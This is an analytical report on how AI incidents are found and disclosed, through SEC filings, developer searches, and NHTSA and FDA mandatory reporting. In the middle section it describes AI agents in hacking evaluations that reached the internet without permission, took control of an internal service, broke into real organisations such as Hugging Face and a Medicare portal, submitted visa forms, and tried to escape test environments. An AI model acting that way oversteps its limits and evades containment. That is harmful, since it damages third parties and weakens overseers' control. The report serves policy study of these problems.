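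Allmendinger and colleagues accept that filings serve investors, but argue that the public has no comparable record elsewhere and that public disclosure gives companies a reason to reduce harm. They cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They would either add impact materiality to the rules or have public authorities fine companies for harms to others, which would make those harms financially material.

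The first half of the reply is stronger than the second. The mining result is encouraging, but it comes from an industry where injuries are easy to count. The researchers say that the paper's AI examples, such as Cruise's recall of the software in all 950 of its vehicles, followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Fines would probably lead companies to disclose more incidents in their filings, but mainly those that a regulator had already found.

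The law also gives companies some reason to stay silent. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act. But describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can count as misleading. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over how it had described the misuse of user data. A company that leaves a type of harm out of its filings may therefore be less exposed to private lawsuits than one that warns of it but doesn't update the warning.

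*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the 8-K model for cyberattacks to AI. Its examples of a material AI incident include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company has to correct for many customers. This would probably raise the 1.7%, because a material incident would trigger a report even without a write-down or a lawsuit. It would do little for the Turkish media outlets, because Google did not bear their losses.

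The SEC may give companies fewer occasions to update their warnings. In May 2026 it proposed letting them report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026).

### Incidents outside the filings

Only about a quarter of the 9,001 merged incidents involve a company registered with the SEC, so filings would miss the rest even if every registered company reported every incident. OpenAI, which the study excludes as a private company, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the companies outside the sample.

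The sample also underrepresents malicious use, which makes up 8% of the incidents the researchers could match to filings, against 43% of all incidents in the merged databases. This is largely because so many malicious-use records name no company. The results therefore provide little evidence about fraud.

Both studies start from incidents already in the news, so the 1.7% is the share of *publicly known* incidents that companies also reported to investors. The share of all incidents is probably lower, because a filing that described a serious failure would often attract press coverage, which would put the incident in the databases.

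Because both studies start from news, they also can't count incidents that became public only through a filing. Allmendinger and colleagues have released data that would allow a search to start from filings instead, since their labels mark passages in which a company describes a harm as having already happened. A researcher could check how many of those events appear in the AIID. Any that don't would be incidents that companies disclosed under securities law and journalists missed.

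## What AI developers find and disclose about their own systems

AI developers rarely reveal their own systems' failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (April 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers read the entries and noted who had first made each incident public. The largest group was victims and other members of the public, such as users who saw a chatbot leak somebody else's data. Journalists, authorities, researchers, whistleblowers and friendly hackers revealed others. Developers and deployers disclosed so little that the study lists failures in their internal processes among those it probably missed.

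These organisations could often have known about the incidents, because their own policies and decisions contributed to 117 of the 202, most often by not telling people how an AI system used their data. A company that trains a model on its customers' profiles knows it is doing so, even if it doesn't regard that as an incident.

The AIAAIC relies mostly on news stories, so the study shows who reveals the incidents that reach the news, but not how many other incidents developers know about or would find if they looked. Some developers looked for such incidents in the summer of 2026.

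### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had cut off the intruder on 13 July, and its later report covered about 17,600 actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

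According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to one of the company's own tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Until the companies shared what they knew, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI hadn't connected the evidence about its agents to the attack.

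OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also taken control of it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

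OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. People had detected the behaviour and the company had records of it, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant it was. An incident can therefore go unrecognised inside a company before anyone has to decide whether to disclose it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the details of the attack slowly. By 24 July, neither had given its exact date, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then published a long account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its notice, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed logins for four accounts on other services, and a few more in separate tests.

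All of this makes up one entry in the AI Incident Database, number 1604, which gives the date of the incident as 11 July.

### What the searches turned up

OpenAI's announcement gave other developers a sudden reason to go through old logs. Anthropic started reviewing its own two days later. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a piece of data. In six of the runs, Claude got into real systems belonging to three organisations.

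Four of the six runs affected the same company, where Claude took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

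| Search | What the developer reviewed | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23–24 July | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 3 incidents, in 6 runs |
| Anthropic, August | Transcripts that the first search missed | 1 more incident, from January 2026 |
| Anthropic, published 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | The same 4 incidents, and no others as severe |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | "Millions" of training and test runs | No total |

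Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who picked runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A spot check of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed all six.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others. From two identical lists of four, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of four incidents. But the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and these aren't, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the second search. The first stage of that search also kept only transcripts with signs of internet access, which reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search would therefore have missed a model that misled an employee without going online.

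The search also ruled out only incidents at least as severe as the four, and milder ones soon turned up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data, with what the company calls minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one model had sent 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

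Google's incidents involved the same outside tester as Anthropic's, a company called Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a test in May. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably helped reveal Google's incidents too.

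Together, these two developers' models had broken into at least seven organisations with no public record. The break-ins are closer to one fault than to seven independent ones, because Irregular had built all the tests involved and its spokesperson attributed Google's incidents to the same security issues that had affected other developers. They show that a group of related incidents can go unnoticed for months, but give little idea of how many remain unnoticed at developers that use other testers or haven't searched.

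### Why the counts vary so widely

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 runs. In nine of them, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, but the two rates measure different things. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and an action outside the scope of a test is a much broader category than a break-in.

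In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a far larger number of cases, in the tens of thousands, in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts to get past safeguards and tests that deliberately provoke misbehaviour. Most of the cases aren't known to have harmed anyone. In this reference's terms, they are mostly hazards, with some near misses and an unknown number of incidents.

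Developers run so many tests that even a rare behavior can occur many times. Anthropic designed one set of tests so that its model Opus 5.5 could complete the tasks only by leaving the test environment, and the model tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of even 10,000, but it isn't OpenAI's disclosure rate, because the larger figure covers both companies and includes many events that nobody would call an incident. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, which may reflect which logs OpenAI had reviewed by October as much as when its agents behaved worst. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in September that the review had gone more slowly than the company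 wanted.

### How long disclosure took

The delays are easier to compare than the counts. In one incident in the table, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

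| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | By September | September | By 24 September | OpenAI and press reports |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | By 18 September | By 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
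| Visa forms (Anthropic) | 1 in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic, then a State Department official |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | About August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |

Each delay includes the time before the developer knew and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months or more, but the company published it six days after finding it. Google didn't know about its incidents for two or three months, and the public learned of them from a newspaper another seven or eight weeks later. A reporting deadline that ran from the date of discovery would have shortened Google's delay significantly but had almost no effect on Anthropic's, because that delay came from nobody having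 looked.

The table probably makes developers look quicker to disclose incidents than they are, because it can include only incidents that have become public. A break-in that a developer has known about since May and still hasn't disclosed would lengthen the average delay if it were counted.

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation here known to have caught the intrusion itself. It went public before OpenAI knew its models were involved, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. In the visa case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites but named no agency. It said it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites and that the organisations had asked not to be named. Those are fair reasons, but leaving out names makes it harder for database editors to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

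### Checks on the developers' accounts

Most of what the public knows about these searches comes from the companies that ran them. In its first post, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It also listed differences from OpenAI's incidents, most of which favoured Anthropic. The facts in the post support some of this. The newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, but the oldest continued its attack after identifying its target as a real company.

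Anthropic and Irregular gave different accounts of the tests. Anthropic counted six runs and wrote that a misconfiguration had left the tests with internet access. In *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, Freestone (2026) reports that Irregular described three runs with permitted internet access. A source told Axios that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on how the tests should run, which may explain the difference.

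OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. By 1 September, two independent testing organisations had released their own analyses of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Outside review had already helped Anthropic, which found its January incident only because it was collecting transcripts for METR.

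How much a reviewer can check depends on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto matters even when unused, because the public never sees reviews that a company blocks. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

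### Tests and products

The Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude and Gemini all happened during tests. They count as AI incidents because they affected real organisations, but they are weak evidence of how often AI products fail.

In these tests, developers turn safeguards off and instruct a model to hack something. Products have safeguards on, and few customers ask for hacking. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. The rate of one in 23,500 is therefore not a good estimate for ordinary use. But people use the products far more than developers test them, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents.

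Harm from a product is harder to find in a log than a failure during testing. In a hacking test, the transcript usually shows which system the model reached. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the transcript looks the same whether the user deletes the answer or files it in court. A log of a conversation about suicide usually doesn't show what the person did afterwards. Customers' logs also contain private material, which is a good reason to limit who reads them.

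The best count of agents misbehaving in everyday use still comes from outsiders. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents on X and argued that only developers' monitoring data could show how many they had missed. Anthropic has now shown that a developer can screen hundreds of millions of transcripts, but the cases it listed came from its own research, training and tests. Searching customers' use in a similar way and publishing the number of cases would reveal much more about harm to the public.

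The two settings sometimes overlap. Mills mentions that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images online belonging to ChatGPT users, who had no part in running those agents.

The number of incidents found in tests will also depend on how much testing takes place. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models after its July disclosures, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. If break-ins during tests become rarer after the summer of 2026, that may be due more to fewer opportunities than to safer models.

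### Records that become evidence

About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, McGregor blamed legal liability for companies' reluctance to share incidents. His argument rests on tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's conduct or product. An incident record lists harms that could be the basis for such lawsuits.

He thinks the risk to AI companies is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. He also points to the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. On this reasoning, the companies that best understand AI failures also have the strongest reason to avoid documenting them.

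The disclosures of 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument. OpenAI admitted that its staff had investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, an admission that could help a plaintiff suing the company. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. Both companies could have fixed their systems without publishing these details.

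But the disclosures fit a narrower version of the claim well. They concern a small number of organisations, most of which seem to have lost little, so the likely damages are modest. They also describe security incidents, which McGregor recommends governments collect first because companies and officials are used to sharing them. None resembles a developer's account of how its chatbot contributed to a death, where the damages could be large and families have already sued.

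Companies made some of these disclosures under pressure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward, AISI published its own findings about Claude, and Google confirmed its incidents on the day Axios covered the Wall Street Journal's report. Anthropic's search is the best evidence against McGregor's argument, since two of the organisations it contacted would probably never have found out otherwise. But Anthropic had just watched a competitor go through the same thing and could expect credit for coming forward.

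Liability may discourage companies from reading their records more than from keeping them. Developers store transcripts because they need them to train and measure models. The evidence of Anthropic's January incident was recorded automatically and sat in its files for about seven months. Once somebody reads such a transcript and calls it an incident, the company can no longer say it didn't know. Lawyers can limit this exposure somewhat. Some of OpenAI's outside experts were retained to assist its counsel, which can help keep their findings from plaintiffs.

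McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could well make products safer, but it wouldn't give researchers any more incidents to count.

### What the government can compel

The US Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over information. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

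Subpoenas solve part of McGregor's problem. A company can't legally destroy documents that the FTC has demanded, and executives have to answer questions about things that nobody wrote down. Subpoenas can also cover incidents in products, which the voluntary disclosures mostly left out. However, material from an FTC investigation normally stays confidential unless the agency brings a case, so the public may learn little. A company that expects more subpoenas also has more reason to avoid putting frank accounts in writing.

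The White House has demanded disclosure more directly. After Anthropic reported the visa forms, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose co-chairs include the FTC's chairman, said notification was "not optional" for AI companies, whatever the law already required. Curi and colleagues note that the group didn't say clearly what would happen to a company that failed to notify.

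An agency that subpoenaed Anthropic's incident reports or its transcripts would not have uncovered the company's first four incidents before Anthropic searched for them. On 20 July 2026, no one had written a report on those break-ins. The transcripts contained the evidence, but the agency would have had to find six runs among 141,006, and the January incident in a set of transcripts that Anthropic itself overlooked the first time it searched.

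## Mandatory reporting for automated vehicles and medical devices

Under a standing duty to report, companies must report every event of a certain kind to an agency as they learn of it, so the agency doesn't need some idea beforehand of what to ask for, as it does with a subpoena. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required such reports for crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required them for medical devices since 1984, long before many devices contained AI.

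### What vehicle companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 requires crash reports for two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in the places it is designed for. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by car insurers, told NHTSA that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

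The order applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash just because its software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The duty starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the information.

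NHTSA relaxed several of the rules in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025.

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after notice | Five days after notice |
| Serious crash, automated driving | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Same |
| Serious crash, Level 2 | Same list | Same list without tow-aways |
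| Other crashes, automated driving | Any property damage, reported monthly | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or the vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved; reported monthly |
| Months without a crash | Report anyway | No report |

The new damage threshold mainly removes minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA accepts that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but says that in its experience "fender benders" rarely lead to an investigation. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis for NHTSA, reports that the vehicle was standing still in about 60% of crashes where the automated system was driving. But $1,000 is a low threshold for a car covered in sensors, so the change may not have removed many reports.

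Filings outnumber crashes because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings about automated driving systems. Jang removed superseded versions, crashes in parking lots and cases where nobody had verified that the system was on, then merged reports of the same crash. This left 2,668 separate crashes up to August 2026.

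Wiacek counted 1,493 crashes up to June 2025. Subtracting that from Jang's total leaves about 1,175 for the next 14 months, or 84 a month, compared with about 72 a month in the first half of 2025. The two counts use different filters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the monthly number of reported crashes kept rising after NHTSA narrowed the rules.

For Level 2 systems, NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. It also expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. That is twice Jang's total for the first five years, so NHTSA either expects very fast growth or is overestimating.

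### How many of these crashes reach the AIID

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 incidents involving automated vehicles in the AIID, dating from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 39 fall between December 2020 and November 2024. Wiacek's yearly figures for cars and other light vehicles add up to 1,003 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024:

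39 / 1,003 ≈ 3.9%

The true coverage is probably lower, because the 39 AIID incidents include near misses and Tesla cars under human supervision, and they start seven months before the federal file. Nobody has matched the two lists case by case.

California's reporting rule provides a second check. Companies that test automated vehicles there must report every collision, however minor. Abraham and colleagues had 793 of these reports. Even if all 75 AIID incidents had been among them, the AIID would have covered only 9.5% of them.

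Coverage may be much higher for serious crashes. Jang found 119 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which someone had a visible or worse injury, an airbag deployed or the other vehicle needed towing. If all 39 AIID incidents were crashes of that kind, the database would have covered about a third of them. Some of the 39 surely weren't, so the actual share is lower.

The AIID's coverage also seems to have fallen. Its vehicle incidents stayed roughly flat at about ten a year over those four years, while the crashes in Wiacek's count rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024. If the AIID incidents were spread evenly, the ratio of AIID incidents to crashes fell from about 7% to 2%. This is a problem for Mengesha and colleagues' method, which compares trends by assuming that coverage stays constant. An analyst with only the AIID would have missed a tripling of reported crashes, and most of that increase probably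 came from more driving.

Monthly counts of AIID incidents and California reports are barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). The AIID has no incidents in more than half of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, while California received at least one report every month. After the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID incidents rose slightly in the same period because the suspension was big news, though the rise was too small to rule out chance.

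Calculating a similar ratio for the OECD's monitor (AIM) would require separating its entries into individual crashes. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Injury and Fire Incidents* (2026), for example, is a single entry that covers a crash in Atlanta and another in Los Angeles.

The AI Incident Database's *Autonomous vehicle systems* page also lists incidents that companies didn't have to report under the order because they weren't crashes. These include a Waymo taxi that stood still while two men harassed its passenger, Waymo cars that honked all night in a San Francisco neighbourhood, and at least 19 occasions when Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It did open an investigation into the school bus incidents, which shows that it doesn't depend on the order alone.

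### What the crash reports leave out

Companies write the reports themselves and can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did in the order's best-known failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff had seen video of the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention it.

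Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. Both amounts are small compared with the cost that General Motors, its owner, later reported for restructuring Cruise. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash was probably the greater deterrent. The omission was unusually easy to expose because the woman was badly hurt and the crash was already in the news. A misleading account of a minor collision would be much harder to catch.

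Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla had sent many of these reports in a single batch and others over time. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Until late reports arrive, the most recent months in the public file look safer than they were, as they do in the AIID.

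The public sees less crash data than NHTSA does. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* allows companies to claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for judging whether the software was at fault. Tesla has routinely withheld its written accounts, while Waymo's are mostly readable. Consumer Reports (2026) and other organisations have commented on the redactions or on how far anyone verifies the public reports.

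NHTSA also removes exact dates and part of each vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. In a Waymo report from June 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the day and street names are blacked out. The report also places Scottsdale, Arizona, in California. NHTSA publishes what companies submit, so mistakes like this stay in. Matching these reports with news stories or police records is slow because they give only a month and a city, and the location is sometimes wrong.

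Even the readable accounts omit a lot. The form has separate fields for injuries, airbags and police involvement, which allowed Jang to check the written accounts against them. A language model judged from each account whether a person would normally have had to report such a crash to the police. It wrongly classified 237 of the 512 crashes in which the form named a police agency as not reportable, because the accounts never mentioned the police. It made the same error for 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment. The contact points on the vehicles indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. A form with fixed questions can therefore preserve facts that a free-text account leaves out.

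Companies never learn about some crashes. Robotaxi operators own their vehicles and record almost everything. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private drivers, and the manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the car sends data over a wireless link (telematics). When NHTSA first released data from the order in 2022, telematics was the most common source of reports. Customer complaints came second for Level 2 cars, and a customer may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

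A rule that counts only the crashes a company knows about biases comparisons between carmakers. Tesla, whose cars transmit detailed data, has filed most of the Level 2 reports. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one without it for that reason alone. The rule also gives companies some reason not to find out about crashes.

### Crash counts without mileage

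The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. NHTSA refused to add mileage in May 2026, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects rather than a way to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that the reports are valuable for spotting incidents but can't support claims that one system is safer than another.

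The early-warning system seems to work. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes, only one of which caused an injury, which was minor. Few of those crashes would have been newsworthy on their own. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said that its crashes per mile had fallen steadily, but nobody can check that from the federal file.

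Where a company publishes its mileage, outsiders can calculate a rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on insurance, does this for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates from Waymo's announcements that its cars drove about 116 million miles there:

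648 / 116 ≈ 5.6 crashes per million miles

The paper puts Waymo's plausible mileage between 100 and 130 million, which gives 5.0 to 6.5 crashes per million miles. The rates for individual cities, about 3 per million in Phoenix and 10 in Austin, are much less reliable because the paper divides the mileage according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to the end of 2025. Austin is a newer market, so its share of recent driving was probably larger and its true crash rate lower.

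These figures can't be compared directly with those for human drivers, who don't report most minor bumps to anyone. Jang cites a 2026 study in which Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. They found that driverless Waymo cars were in 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

Companies also fill in the same form differently. In the field for the type of driver, Waymo enters "None" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the crashes from 2021 to 2024 for "None" would return 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle needed towing in 791 crashes, compared with 159 crashes in which the other vehicle did, because fleets tow cars that can't resume driving themselves even if the damage is slight.

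### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA puts the medical device reports it receives into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report, by the same deadline, any malfunction that would probably cause or contribute to one if it happened again, which makes this duty broader than the one in the vehicle order. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily.

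AI failures are hard to find in the FDA's device reports because the form has fields for the product's name and a problem code, but none for whether the device uses AI or whether an algorithm contributed to the problem. Researchers therefore search for reports about each device on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. This turns up many problems unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable on a scanner that uses AI software.

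Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports found this way for *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The share that involved the AI could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%.

In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. That averages just over one report per device, but most of the reports involved two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so most of the other devices must have had few reports or none. Those devices may be very safe or little used, or their users may not recognize failures when they happen.

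Existing reports mostly describe visible faults. In *More than Algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues studied 266 events involving devices that use machine learning and found that problems with input data contributed to 82% of them. Such problems are often easy to notice, for example when the software rejects an image.

A wrong answer that looks normal is much harder to notice. Suppose software for reading mammograms fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist also misses it, and another doctor finds the cancer a year later. To file a report, someone would have to return to the old scan, find out what the software displayed, and conclude that it influenced the radiologist. Babic and colleagues add that an AI device can become less accurate as patients or equipment change, with no single event to report.

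### How much harm in medicine goes unreported

No study has measured what share of AI device failures is reported to the FDA. The best evidence comes from medicine more generally, where researchers can look for harm in patients' records and check whether anyone reported it.

The oldest and most directly relevant estimate is from 1986, when the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Manufacturers already had to report problems, but Congress didn't require hospitals to do so until 1990. The figure is therefore a poor guide to current reporting, but it shows that requiring manufacturers to report achieves little when the people who see the failures don't have to tell them.

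*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report therefore represents about 17 reactions at the median, and from about 6 to 50 across that range. Even in a well-studied field, the multiplier is very uncertain.

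More recent work has examined an earlier step, whether the hospital itself records the harm. The inspector general of the US health department had reviewers look for harm in the records of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. Its 2012 report found that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm to patients from October 2008. A 2025 report found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm to patients from October 2018. The two reviews may have counted capture slightly differently, so it is uncertain how much recording improved.

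Multiplying the number of AI device reports by 17 would be a mistake. The drug studies mostly concern doctors who recognised a reaction, or could have, and didn't report it. An algorithm's error may leave no symptom that points to the software, so under-reporting could easily be worse. It could be much lower for a glucose monitor whose users complain directly to the manufacturer.

### What the duties fixed

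Under the order, companies reported about 26 robotaxi crashes for every robotaxi incident in the AIID. The order also made reporting faster. AIID vehicle reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, but a few very late reports raise that average, and the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of about 17 days. Companies that comply with the order now report serious crashes to NHTSA within five days of learning of them, and NHTSA publishes the data monthly.

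Compliance is less consistent for medical devices. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022 in *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (2025). Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within the 30-day limit and another 9% over six months after learning of the event. Many of the rest had missing or unusable dates. Mandatory reporting has produced many reports, but researchers can't easily identify the ones that concern AI, and MAUDE doesn't record how often each device is used.

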